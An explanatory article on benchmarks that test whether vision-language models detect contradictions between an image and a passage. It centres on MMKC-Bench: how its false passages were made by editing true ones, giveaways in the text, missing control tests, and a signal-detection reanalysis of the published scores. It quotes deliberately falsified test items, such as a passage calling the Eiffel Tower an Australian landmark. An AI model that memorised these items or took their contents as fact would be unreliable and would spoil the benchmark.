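# Detecting contradictions between a passage and an image with vision-language models

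## What the test asks and why it was introduced

Conflict detection is a test for vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text (some papers call them "large multimodal models"). A tester gives the model an image and a passage and asks whether there is a conflict, and the model must answer yes or no. In one example from the benchmark MMKC-Bench, a fixed set of test items, the image is a photograph of the Sydney Opera House. The first sentence of the passage names the building as the Eiffel Tower, and the second describes the Eiffel Tower as "an Australian landmark building". The right answer is yes. Jia, Du and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, made the passage by changing the building's name in a correct one, which is why the word "Australian" remains. With the correct passage, the right answer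 would be no.

The image and the passage together are the evidence, and a vision-language model processes them using three main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), usually one for each small patch. An alignment module converts these vectors into the form that the third part, a large language model, uses to represent words. The language model then processes the image and text as one sequence and produces its answer one word or piece of a word at a time.

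The model processes the passage and the image differently before combining them. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) point out in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* that this difference begins at the first step, when the model breaks its input into units, so a model is not guaranteed to treat the same content alike in both forms. In the Opera House item, the passage names a building, but the photograph contains no name, so the model has to work out which building it shows before comparing it with the text.

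To do that, the model must already know what the Opera House looks like. Researchers call such knowledge parametric because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. In practice, parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state without being given evidence, so researchers test for it by asking the model questions. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) checked that a model could identify the person, building or artwork and recall the relevant fact before they introduced any conflict, and they dropped the items where it could not. Parametric knowledge can be wrong, and it can become outdated because training data end at some date.

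### Why the evidence disagrees

Developers deal with stale and missing knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches an outside source for material relevant to the user's question and adds it to the model's input. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) regard conflicts as inevitable with this method, because retrieval adds new text without changing the model's old parameters.

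More can go wrong when images are involved. *CC-VQA* (2026), which proposes a way of reducing such conflicts, describes the usual procedure. The knowledge base is a collection of articles, each with its own image. The user supplies a photograph and a question, a similarity function finds the entries that match them best, and the system selects relevant sections of those articles and passes them to the model along with the photograph. A photograph of one building can retrieve an article about another that looks similar, so the model receives a picture of one and a text about the other. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) also mentions faulty sensors, human errors in reporting data, and deliberate attacks as causes of conflict.

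Xu and colleagues give two causes of conflict between retrieved text and a model's parametric knowledge: outdated training data and misinformation planted in the retrieved text. The model does better to rely on the retrieved text in the first case and on its parametric knowledge in the second, so a blanket instruction to follow the passage, or to ignore it, will fail in one of them.

### Kinds of conflict

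The standard classification, also from Xu and colleagues, sorts conflicts by where the two incompatible pieces of information are. Papers as recent as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still use it. For example, a model asked which national team has won the most football World Cups may have learned that it is Brazil, with five.

- A retrieved document names Germany. This is a context-memory conflict: something in the input contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.
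- A second retrieved document names Brazil. The two documents are now in an inter-context conflict, whatever the model itself has learned.
- The model answers "Brazil" to one wording of the question and "Italy" to another, with no documents at all. This is an intra-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes it mainly to contradictions in the training data.

Vision-language models have their own form of intra-memory conflict. *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes models whose vision and language components contain inconsistent knowledge, so a model can give different answers to the same question when it is asked about a picture and when it is asked in words.

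The survey dealt with text, while *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers three sources of knowledge: the image, the text and the model's memory. It defines a conflict between two sources as a pair of factual statements, one from each, that cannot both be true. Two of the three pairings matter most for the detection test.

In an image-text conflict, the passage contains a claim that the image shows to be false. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) distinguishes three kinds, in which the passage mentions an object that is not in the image, gives an object the wrong attribute, or gets the relationship between objects wrong. Since the image and the passage are both part of the input, this is a conflict between pieces of context.

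In a text-memory conflict, the passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, and the image does not show which is correct. For example, MMKC-Bench pairs a photograph of Elon Musk with a passage that gives his birth year as 1974. He was born in 1971, but the year cannot be determined from the photograph.

| Sources that disagree | Standard kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image and passage (image-text conflict) | Inter-context | Photograph of the Opera House, passage naming the Eiffel Tower |
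| Passage and parametric knowledge (text-memory conflict) | Context-memory | Photograph of Musk, passage with the wrong birth year |
| Image and parametric knowledge | Context-memory | Picture of a blue banana |
| Two parts of parametric knowledge | Intra-memory | Different answers to two wordings of one question |

The Opera House item doesn't fit neatly into its row in the table. A model can use the photograph to reject the name "Eiffel Tower" only if it has learned what at least one of the two buildings looks like, so the item also depends on parametric knowledge. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is an Australian landmark is also false, but no photograph of Sydney can show that. Jia and colleagues classify conflicts differently. They treat an image and its passage as a single piece of evidence, so a pair with a false passage counts as a context-memory conflict, and they reserve the term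 "inter-context" for two pairs that contradict each other.

### Missing a conflict and overriding it

Suppose the tester shows a model the Opera House item and asks what building is in the image, without mentioning any conflict. The model correctly answers that it is the Sydney Opera House, and the passage has no visible effect on the answer. The model could give this same answer whether or not it noticed the conflict. "Noticing" here means only that the model's internal processing registered the disagreement between the passage and the picture, and it implies nothing about awareness. The model may have registered no disagreement, or it may have registered one, but the name it associates with the picture outweighed the name from the passage.

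The ambiguity does more harm when the passage is right. For example, a system may retrieve this year's figure while the model outputs the one it learned two years ago, and the developer cannot tell from the answer whether the new figure reached the model.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, illustrate the same problem with a model that is shown a picture of a blue banana and answers "yellow" when asked its colour. Either the model never properly encoded the blue, or it did, but the learned association between bananas and yellow overrode it at a later stage. They call the process that selects between two competing answers arbitration.

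A model can miss a contradiction for more than one reason. Hua and colleagues paired a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked models to report what was in either the picture or the caption. They considered three possible reasons for a wrong answer. The model might fail to encode one of the inputs, encode both but fail to detect that they are inconsistent, or represent one kind of input more prominently than the other, regardless of which one the question is about. In the third case, the model could encode both inputs and their inconsistency and still report the wrong one.

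Tang and colleagues distinguish between objective and effective conflicts. An objective conflict is an incompatibility between facts that depends only on the input and the model's parametric knowledge, not on what the model does with them. An effective conflict occurs when the model relies on the incompatible facts at a particular step of its reasoning. In their formulation, the probability of an effective conflict at a given step is less than one even when the input contains an objective conflict. Whoever builds a test item can therefore guarantee that the input contains a conflict, but not that the model will rely on the conflicting facts.

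The difference matters in practice because the two failures need different fixes. A model that misses conflicts needs to get better at perceiving the image or comparing it with the text. *CAER* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an add-on for this purpose. The add-on uses each claim in the text as a query to find the relevant parts of the image, and estimates from them whether the image contradicts the claim. It then generates the answer through one of two separately learned components, one for inputs that the image supports and one for inputs that it contradicts.

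If the model detects the conflict but overrides it, a better detector adds no new information. The fix has to change how the model chooses between the competing answers. Context-aware decoding, one technique in the survey by Xu and colleagues, compares the probabilities of the model's possible outputs with and without the retrieved text and amplifies the difference. This can work only if the text has already affected those probabilities.

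A model is also sometimes right to override the passage, as when the passage replaces the Opera House with the Eiffel Tower. But a user could reasonably complain that the model gave no sign of the disagreement between the passage and the image, and that complaint led to the detection test.

### From text to images

In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argued that a language model should let the user decide between conflicting sources. To do this, the model would have to identify the conflict, pinpoint the disputed information, and give a separate answer based on each source. They tested the first ability using only text, with the yes-or-no question "Does the given context conflict with what you know?"

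Comparable benchmarks for vision-language models came later, with several appearing in 2024. One covered conflicts with common sense, and another compared the answers models gave when they used different abilities, such as reading the text in an image and answering questions about the image. This group also includes work by Zhu, Liu and colleagues on inconsistent vision and language components. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced MMKC-Bench in May 2025, in the first version of their paper. They argued that most earlier benchmarks focused on conflicts within a model's memory, few required factual knowledge about the people and things in the pictures, and nearly all recorded what models did under conflict without testing whether they could detect it.

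MMKC-Bench tests models in two ways. One task presents ordinary questions alongside false evidence and records whether the model's answer changes. The other tests whether the model can say that there is a conflict. Together, the results help distinguish a model that misses the conflict from one that notices it but overrides the evidence. A model that keeps its own answer to the ordinary question and answers "no" to the direct question appears to have missed the conflict. If it keeps its own answer but answers "yes" to the direct question, it can at least detect the conflict, so overriding is the more likely explanation. This inference assumes that a model that can report a conflict when asked also registers it when not asked.

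The detection task comes in two forms. In the full-evidence setting, which the papers call "coarse-grained" detection, the model judges the whole passage with its image. In the single-sentence setting, which they call "fine-grained" detection, the model judges just one sentence from the passage, such as the one with Musk's year of birth. Jia and colleagues took the idea of fine-grained detection from the text-only work of 2023.

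A revised version of the paper, published in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the models tested. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two families of open models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. All are several generations behind the models in use at the end of 2026.

The move from text to images also made the question harder to interpret. In the text-only test, the question is whether the passage conflicts with what the model knows. An item in MMKC-Bench also contains a picture, so a model that answers "yes" may be responding to the picture, to its own memory of the subject, or to both.

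## How test items are built and what conflicts with what

Each item in MMKC-Bench starts as a pair, k = (i, d), where i is an image and d is a description that fits it. Jia and colleagues change one element of the description to make the conflicting pair, k_c = (i_c, d_c). For a photograph of the Sydney Opera House, for example, d names the Opera House and d_c names the Eiffel Tower. In the formal definition, i_c is a second photograph of the same subject, but in the account of how the items were built, it is the original photograph. In both versions, the image still shows the Opera House and only the text is false.

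### From a Wikipedia article to a false passage

Jia and colleagues first chose categories of visually recognisable things, such as people and buildings. They filled each category with its best-known members, which they took from existing datasets or from lists generated by a language model. A model can probably recognise these well-known subjects, but its training data probably also contain a great deal of text about every one of them, so it may be able to check a passage from memory without using the picture.

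Jia and colleagues took a description of each subject from Wikipedia and discarded any shorter than 30 words. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to condense the rest to three or four sentences without adding anything or changing the meaning. They then downloaded photographs from Google, removed the poor ones by hand, and made sure each subject had at least three.

GPT-4o also wrote the false passages. For misnamed subjects, it was prompted to replace the name and leave all other information the same. It produced two false versions of each item. Tests with a single piece of evidence use one of them, chosen at random, and tests with two contradictory pieces use both.

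The benchmark has two other types of item. For entity-knowledge items, the researchers compiled three facts about each person (date of birth, nationality and occupation) and three about each brand logo (founding date, founder and main products). GPT-4o then changed only one fact. For visual-semantic items, they took pictures of gestures, body movements, facial expressions and symbols from MMKE-Bench, an earlier dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. GPT-4o then replaced each picture's meaning with another of the same kind, such as "happy" with "sad".

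Human reviewers then checked every image for accuracy and relevance. After the editing, they removed unsuitable items, rewrote ambiguous questions and corrected wrong answers.

| Type | What the edit changes | Categories | Items | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | The name of the subject | 13 | 757 | 2,271 |
| Entity knowledge | One fact about the subject | 6 | 669 | 669 |
| Visual semantic | The meaning of a gesture, expression or symbol | 4 | 147 | 441 |

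These rows add up to 1,573 items and 3,381 images, the totals in the May 2025 version. The text of the AAAI version gives totals of 1,593 items and 2,701 images, but the rows of its table are unchanged. Jia and colleagues mention there that one image can serve several items, which might explain the lower number of images but would not explain the 20 extra items.

### What each type contradicts

The Opera House item belongs to the entity-recognition type, in which the photograph contradicts the name in the passage.

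A visual-semantic item pairs a photograph of someone making the OK sign with the sentence "This is a gesture of rejection." To detect the contradiction, a model must interpret the sign but doesn't have to identify the person. Gestures get their meanings from convention, and the OK sign is an insult in some countries, so this kind of contradiction is less clear-cut than a misnamed building.

The Musk item, of the entity-knowledge type, contradicts only the model's stored knowledge, since a photograph can't show a year of birth. The passage also begins by naming him, so a model without the photograph would have the same relevant information.

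Some entity-knowledge items are less independent of their pictures. In the example prompt for occupations, GPT-4o changes Musk from a businessman to a singer or a chef. If the photograph showed a footballer during a match, it would be some evidence against "chef". Whether an item of this type is purely a text-memory conflict therefore depends on which fact GPT-4o changed and on the item's photograph.

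The correct answer to all these items is "yes, there is a conflict," but models can get them wrong for different reasons. A model with excellent vision that never learned when Musk was born would catch the misnamed building but miss the wrong year, and that error would not measure how well it compares images with text. An average over the whole benchmark mixes this ability with factual recall, and a large share of the items depend purely on memory.

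### The giveaway in the text

The rule that only the name may change also causes a problem for the entity-recognition items. In the example in Jia and colleagues' prompt, the original passage describes the White House, its location in the United States and its neoclassical design. The edit changes the name to the Forbidden City but keeps the location and design. Anyone who knows that the Forbidden City is in Beijing can reject the edited passage without seeing the image. The passage in which the Eiffel Tower became "an Australian landmark building" has the same defect.

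The giveaway is more obvious in some items than in others. The second false version in the same prompt replaces the White House with the Empire State Building, which is also in the United States. The sentence about location therefore stays true, and only a reader who knows the building is Art Deco would object to "neoclassical". The human reviewers would have had no reason to remove such passages, since the prompt calls for these leftover facts.

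A model could therefore do well on the test by checking the passage against its own memory and ignoring the photograph. It would correctly answer "yes" for the altered passages, where it would find errors, and "no" for the originals, where it would find none. This works for entity-knowledge items by design, and for entity-recognition items whenever the remaining facts don't fit the new name. These two types make up 1,426 of the 1,573 items, or 91%. The visual-semantic items are harder to solve this way, at least when the description is as short as "This is a gesture of rejection", which is plausible on its own.

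Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, had already found this problem in TamperedNews, an earlier dataset whose creators had replaced the names of people, places and events in news articles with other names. One task was to decide which of two articles belonged with a photograph. Luo and colleagues trained a model on only the names in the articles, without the photographs. It chose correctly 90% of the time on one set of swapped people, compared with 93% for the dataset creators' system, which used both image and text. On one set of swapped places, the text-only model scored 96% and the image-and-text system 76%.

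The comparison with MMKC-Bench is imperfect because the text-only model had trained on TamperedNews and could learn the typical signs of a swapped name. The models that Jia and colleagues tested had no such training, so they would have to find the errors using general knowledge. That would not be hard for subjects as famous as the Eiffel Tower.

### Controls that separate the picture from the text

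To measure directly how often the text alone reveals an alteration, the tester removes the photograph, asks whether anything in the passage is false, and counts how often the model still tells altered passages from original ones. Replacing the photograph with a blank image serves a similar purpose while keeping the input format the same.

A mismatched image is a stricter control because it changes the right answer. The tester pairs the original, correct passage about the Opera House with a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. Since the passage is accurate, a model that checks only the text will find no error.

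| Evidence | Right answer | Answer from checking the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opera House photograph, original passage | No conflict | No conflict |
| Opera House photograph, passage with the name changed to "Eiffel Tower" | Conflict | Conflict |
| Eiffel Tower photograph, original passage about the Opera House | Conflict | No conflict |

Luo and colleagues built their dataset on this principle. Each caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with another, so the caption alone doesn't reveal the right answer. A model that ignores the photographs can do no better than 50%. MMKC-Bench already has several photographs of each building, so its entity-recognition items could be rearranged in the same way without writing any new text.

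#### Black images in visual entailment

The best-documented blank-image results come from visual entailment, a task closely related to the conflict test. The model receives an image and a sentence and must decide whether the image supports the sentence ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or leaves the matter open ("neutral"). In *Visual Entailment* (2019), which introduced the task, a small network given only the sentences chose the right label 66.71% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The paper's image-based model reached 71.16%, less than five percentage points higher.

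That network had trained on the dataset. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) instead tested a general-purpose vision-language model that they did not train on the task for this experiment. They used Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from 2024 with 11 billion parameters, to study the effect of removing visual information. Their 14,740 test items came from a corrected version of the same dataset. The model saw the real photographs in one run, randomly cropped photographs in another, and plain black images in a third. Each run used two prompts, which differed only in the order of the three labels.

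| Image | Accuracy (prompt 1 / prompt 2) | "Entailment" answers | "Contradiction" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 44.5% / 41.3% | 57.1% / 82.7% | 9.5% / 6.5% |
| Random crop | 34.4% / 38.0% | 46.5% / 58.6% | 1.5% / 3.1% |
| Black image | 36.0% / 36.9% | 84.2% / 90.0% | 0.8% / 1.0% |

Llama's accuracy fell by only four to nine points when black images replaced the photographs, and Pitta and colleagues infer that the model makes limited use of visual information. Llama's low accuracy with the real photographs weakens that inference, because its score had little room to fall. A model that always answered "entailment" would be right on 35% of the items, about as often as Llama was with black images. One that always answered "contradiction" would score 39%, not far below Llama's best result with the real photographs.

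"Contradiction" was the correct label for 39% of the items, but the model chose it only about 1% of the time when given black images. It also rarely chose "neutral", the sensible answer when the picture shows nothing. Instead, it described things that weren't there. Given a black image and the phrase "2 basketball players", it chose "entailment" and explained that the image showed two people in basketball jerseys.

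Running the same blank-image control on MMKC-Bench could give a misleading result. If a model treats a blank picture as agreeing with whatever the text claims, it will answer "no conflict" to nearly everything. Its accuracy will fall towards zero on conflicting items and rise towards 100% on consistent ones, averaging near 50%. The tester might conclude that the model had relied on the photographs, when the result reflects only how it responds to blank images. Testing the model on the passage alone, with a question that doesn't mention a picture, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

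#### How to word the control

More capable models also describe pictures that nobody gave them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the visual material. One of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Jia and colleagues also tested. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had reached with the visual material. Guessing explains some of this, because most of the questions were multiple-choice, but not all of it. On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 academic questions with four options each, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 correctly without the images, compared with about 430 expected from guessing.

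Without the image, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. This was true on all three benchmarks they used for the comparison. A control test in which the model is told that the image is missing can therefore underestimate how much of the ordinary score comes from the text.

Asadi and colleagues recommend deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the picture. On three benchmarks, this removed about three-quarters of the questions. The method would work badly for a yes-or-no test. A model that answers at random gets half the items right, so three such models would together remove about seven-eighths of the items, including good ones. For MMKC-Bench, it makes more sense to keep all the items and compare scores with and without the photographs.

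People can take the same tests. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a procedure in which five annotators answer each item from the picture alone and five others answer it from the text alone, without looking anything up. If the text placed the Eiffel Tower in Australia, the five readers would probably spot the error without the picture. They would be less reliable on the architecture of the Empire State Building, which a language model may well know.

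#### No such control exists for MMKC-Bench

Neither version of the MMKC-Bench paper reports testing the models with the text alone, a blank image or a mismatched image, and no later paper appears to have done so. The models' average detection accuracy was between 75% and 79%, but it is unknown how accurate they would be without the photographs.

The closest experiment, by Paraselli and colleagues, used facts about celebrities from MMKC-Bench and added material from Wikimedia Commons. They gave models a false statement about a person, then asked about the fact it misstated. The prompt either named the person or showed a photograph instead. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Jia and colleagues also tested, kept its remembered answer about a person's occupation in 26% of cases with the name and 61% with the photograph. For birth years, it did so in 2% of cases in both conditions.

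This experiment measures which of the conflicting answers a model gives, which doesn't reveal whether the model detected the conflict. But it shows that replacing a name with a photograph can greatly change a model's behaviour for one kind of fact and not change it at all for another. A control on MMKC-Bench would therefore need separate results for each kind of fact.

### Edited contradictions and natural ones

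Jia and colleagues created conflicts by editing true passages because real conflicts are hard to collect. They acknowledge that this "inevitably introduces a distribution gap" between their benchmark and natural data, and call for future benchmarks made from real cases.

The Opera House item shows one form that gap can take. When a retrieval system confuses two buildings, it supplies an accurate article about the wrong one. The photograph of the Opera House would arrive with a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Fact-checking the passage would find no error, so the model could detect the problem only by comparing the passage with the photograph. An editing rule can put the Eiffel Tower in Australia, but a retrieval system would rarely find a passage that does. For this kind of failure, the mismatched-image control is closer to real use than the benchmark itself.

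The entity-knowledge items are more realistic, since articles do contain wrong dates, but they don't represent outdated information very well. Outdated information used to be true, such as a person's former employer or last year's record holder, whereas Musk's birth year was never 1974.

News offers more natural material, because people often attach a real photograph to the wrong story. Luo and colleagues took genuine photographs and captions from four news organisations and created mismatches by having software pair each caption with a plausible photograph from another story. On a sample of 200 pairs, workers recognised 96% of the true pairs but only 35% of the false ones, for an overall accuracy of 66%.

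*COSMOS* (2021) collects photographs that appeared with different captions in different news sources. A benchmark built from real material can still be biased. *VERITE* (2023), which introduced another benchmark of real-world image-caption pairs, reports that the COSMOS benchmark is biased towards the text, so a good text-only detector could do well on it. Another widely used dataset, built from Twitter posts, was biased towards the images.

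Some test items use contradictions that occur naturally in scientific papers. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) built *PRISMM-Bench* by searching 18,009 peer reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference for complaints that parts of a paper disagreed. They used only rejected or withdrawn papers, because authors usually fix such errors when they revise. A language model picked out 6,056 possible cases, and human annotators confirmed 384 of them in 353 papers. Some were mismatches between a figure and the text, others between two figures or within a single figure.

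Selch and colleagues argue that artificial errors are often obvious and unlike real ones. The 21 models they tested scored between 27.8% and 53.9% on multiple-choice questions about the real errors, where guessing would score 25%. These scores can't be compared with accuracy on MMKC-Bench to show that natural conflicts are harder, because the MMKC-Bench question has two possible answers instead of four and covers celebrities and landmarks instead of technical diagrams.

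At first, the wording and length of the answer options in their benchmark also often gave away the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description of the inconsistency 57.6% of the time without seeing any part of the paper. The contradictions were real, but a language model had drafted the options and introduced these cues. Rewriting the options in a uniform, structured format reduced Gemini's accuracy without the paper to 34.0%.

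*When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines natural contradictions with a text-only control. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote reviews of 31 complete papers from the same collection. In the text-only condition, the models received each paper's text with a placeholder for every figure. For contradictions visible only in a figure, the graders accepted none of these reviews as having identified the problem. When the models received the full pages and were told which figure to look at, the graders accepted 15.8%.

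The graders were language models and probably too generous. In a human audit of other reviews from the same project, both readers confirmed only 10 of 19 accepted diagnoses. A well-built item should still produce a zero when the picture is missing, as happened here, but the result would be stronger evidence if the models had found more of the contradictions when they could see the figures.

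## The yes-or-no question and how answers are scored

Jia and colleagues report a model's accuracy separately for altered evidence, where the right answer is "yes", and for original evidence, where it is "no". They average the two, so conflicting and consistent items count equally.

A model can score 50% on this scale without any ability. If it always answers "no", it gets every consistent item right and every conflicting item wrong, and if it always answers "yes", it does the reverse. Both strategies average 50%, as does random guessing. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) makes the same point about a test in which models judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal. A model can score 50% on that test by answering "yes" every time, without looking at the pictures.

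### Results with the full evidence

The AAAI version of the paper gives these results for the full-evidence setting. Each pair lists accuracy on conflicting items, then accuracy on consistent items.

| Model | Entity recognition | Entity knowledge | Visual semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% / 92% | 51% / 89% | 89% / 67% | 79% |
| InternVL3-8B | 44% / 95% | 67% / 98% | 72% / 87% | 75% |
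| GPT-4o mini | 88% / 73% | 76% / 66% | 82% / 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% / 89% | 69% / 75% | 78% / 82% | 78% |

The models have overall scores within four points of each other but make quite different errors. InternVL3 rarely marks a correct passage as wrong, but it misses more than half of the misnamed subjects. GPT-4o mini detects 88% of the misnamed subjects but marks 27% of the correct passages as wrong.

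The overall column is also less exact than it looks. A plain average of the three types gives InternVL3 77% and GPT-4o mini 75%, which reverses their order in the column. Weighting each type by its number of items doesn't reproduce all four printed figures either, so a difference of a point or two between models' overall scores isn't meaningful.

Jia and colleagues claim in the heading of their first finding that models generally do better on conflicting items than on consistent ones. But in the text below it, they report higher accuracy on consistent items in 8 of 12 cases, which matches the table. The May 2025 version has the same contradiction, but the count is 5 of 9 cases because that version didn't yet include Gemini.

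The count of 8 also doesn't show how the results varied by model. InternVL3 and Gemini did better on consistent items for all three types, GPT-4o mini did better on conflicting items for all three, and Qwen was mixed. If consistent items were simply easier, GPT-4o mini should have done better on them too. A more natural explanation is that the models differ in how readily they answer "yes".

### Separating sensitivity from response bias

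Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates a model's ability to tell the two classes apart from its tendency to favour one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to language models deciding when to act. It describes an observer who has some amount of evidence on each trial and reports a signal whenever that amount exceeds a threshold. In the conflict test, the signal is a contradiction. Two models with equally good evidence can give very different answers if one has a higher threshold.

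The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of conflicting items to which the model answers "yes". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of consistent items to which it wrongly answers "yes", or one minus its accuracy on consistent items. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") and response bias (c, for "criterion") are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model answers "yes" equally often whether or not there is a conflict. A positive c means it leans towards "no", and a negative c means it leans towards "yes".

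Jia and colleagues don't report either measure, but both follow from their published rates. For entity recognition, the calculation goes like this:

| | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| z(H) | −0.15 | 1.18 |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −0.61 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.49 | 1.79 |
| Response bias, c | 0.90 | −0.28 |

GPT-4o mini is somewhat better than InternVL3 at telling misnamed subjects from correctly named ones, but the two models differ more in bias. InternVL3 leans strongly towards "no", while GPT-4o mini leans mildly towards "yes". Without these biases, and with their sensitivities unchanged, InternVL3 would score about 77% and GPT-4o mini about 81%. Their actual scores are 69% and 80%, so most of the 11-point gap comes from InternVL3's bias towards "no".

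Models with similar accuracy can also differ in bias. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 80% and 81% on entity recognition, and both have a d′ of about 1.8. But Gemini misses 28% of the conflicts, while GPT-4o mini misses 12% and raises more than twice as many false alarms. A developer who wanted to catch as many retrieval errors as possible would prefer GPT-4o mini, and one whose users were tired of needless warnings would prefer Gemini.

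The same calculation for every type gives the following values, with d′ first and c second.

| Model | Entity recognition | Entity knowledge | Visual semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.5 / +0.1 | 1.3 / +0.6 | 1.7 / −0.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.5 / +0.9 | 2.5 / +0.8 | 1.7 / +0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.8 / −0.3 | 1.1 / −0.1 | 1.2 / −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 / +0.3 | 1.2 / +0.1 | 1.7 / +0.1 |

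A single score for conflict detection would not describe InternVL3 or Qwen well, because each model's sensitivity varies with the type of error. InternVL3 has the lowest overall score in the paper, but its sensitivity to false facts about people and brands is about twice that of any other model. Qwen is the most sensitive to wrong names but only moderately sensitive to wrong facts.

The bias column also explains the "8 of 12" finding. c is positive whenever accuracy is higher on consistent items than on conflicting ones, so the 8 cases are those in which a model leaned towards "no". A model with no ability to detect conflicts would produce the same pattern if it usually answered "no", though Jia and colleagues read the result as a sign that models "detect more accurately" when there is no conflict.

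These values are approximate. The published rates are rounded to two decimal places, which matters most near 0 and 1. Because of rounding alone, InternVL3's d′ for entity knowledge could be anywhere between 2.4 and 2.6. The visual-semantic type has only 147 items, and if the test used each of them once, a hit rate of 82% has a margin of error of about six points. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for conflicting and consistent items, and one pair of rates isn't enough to check this.

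When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite and the calculation fails. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of items before dividing, so 147 out of 147 becomes 147.5 out of 148. None of the MMKC-Bench rates is extreme enough to need the correction.

#### Precision and F1

Wang and colleagues instead scored their text-only test by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, recall is another name for the hit rate, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Reporting precision and recall separately showed that the language model they tested leaned strongly towards "no conflict".

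F1 on its own can mislead as badly as accuracy. On a balanced set, a model that ignores its input and always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. InternVL3's rates for entity recognition give a lower F1, 0.59, even though it clearly separates the two classes.

### Whether the models detect conflicts reliably

Every model is well above chance on every type, so the answers carry information about whether the evidence has been altered. But ten of the twelve d′ values lie between 1.1 and 1.8, and *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* labels a d′ of 1 "moderate" and 2 "strong". These results support a weaker claim than that of Jia and colleagues, who conclude from average accuracies of 75% to 79% that models are "capable of reliably detecting the existence of knowledge conflicts".

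"Reliably" should also mean that a user can count on the answer, but the individual error rates are discouraging. InternVL3 misses 56% of the misnamed subjects, and Qwen misses 49% of the false facts. GPT-4o mini misses the fewest of both, but it wrongly flags 27% to 37% of correct passages, depending on the type.

False alarms matter more in use than in the benchmark, because most retrieved passages presumably fit their images. If 50 out of 1,000 passages named the wrong subject and both models performed at their benchmark rates, GPT-4o mini would catch 44 of them and raise about 257 false alarms, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. InternVL3 would catch 22 and raise about 48 false alarms, so about a third of its warnings would be right, but it would miss more than half of the errors. The benchmark scores of 80% and 69% don't reflect this, because they are calculated as if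 half of all passages were wrong.

The d′ score also does not correct for clues in the text that give away the answer, because a hit counts the same whether or not the model used the photograph.

Scores fall further on harder material. *CrossCheck-Bench* contains about 15,000 questions at three levels of difficulty, built from real-world documents and images with artificial contradictions. The 13 models tested did consistently worse as the tasks moved from matching what is visible to detecting logical contradictions. Most recognised individual entities well but failed when they had to combine several clues to find the conflict. In MMKC-Bench, spotting one false name or fact is always enough to find the conflict, so its results are little evidence of how models handle contradictions that require combining clues.

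### What the question asks the model to compare

The question "Is there a conflict?" doesn't specify what the passage might conflict with. The text-only question specified "what you know". With a photograph, a tester could instead ask whether the passage conflicts with the image, and the right answer is sometimes different.

| Evidence | Does the passage conflict with the image? | Does it conflict with what you know? |
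|---|---|---|
| Opera House photograph, passage naming the Eiffel Tower as "an Australian landmark building" | Yes | Yes |
| Musk photograph, passage with 1974 as his birth year | No | Yes |
| Eiffel Tower photograph, accurate article about the Opera House | Yes | No |

The row for Musk affects the scoring because MMKC-Bench counts "yes" as the only right answer to all 669 altered entity-knowledge items. If the question mentioned only the image, an accurate model would answer "no" to most of them, and the benchmark would count those correct answers as misses.

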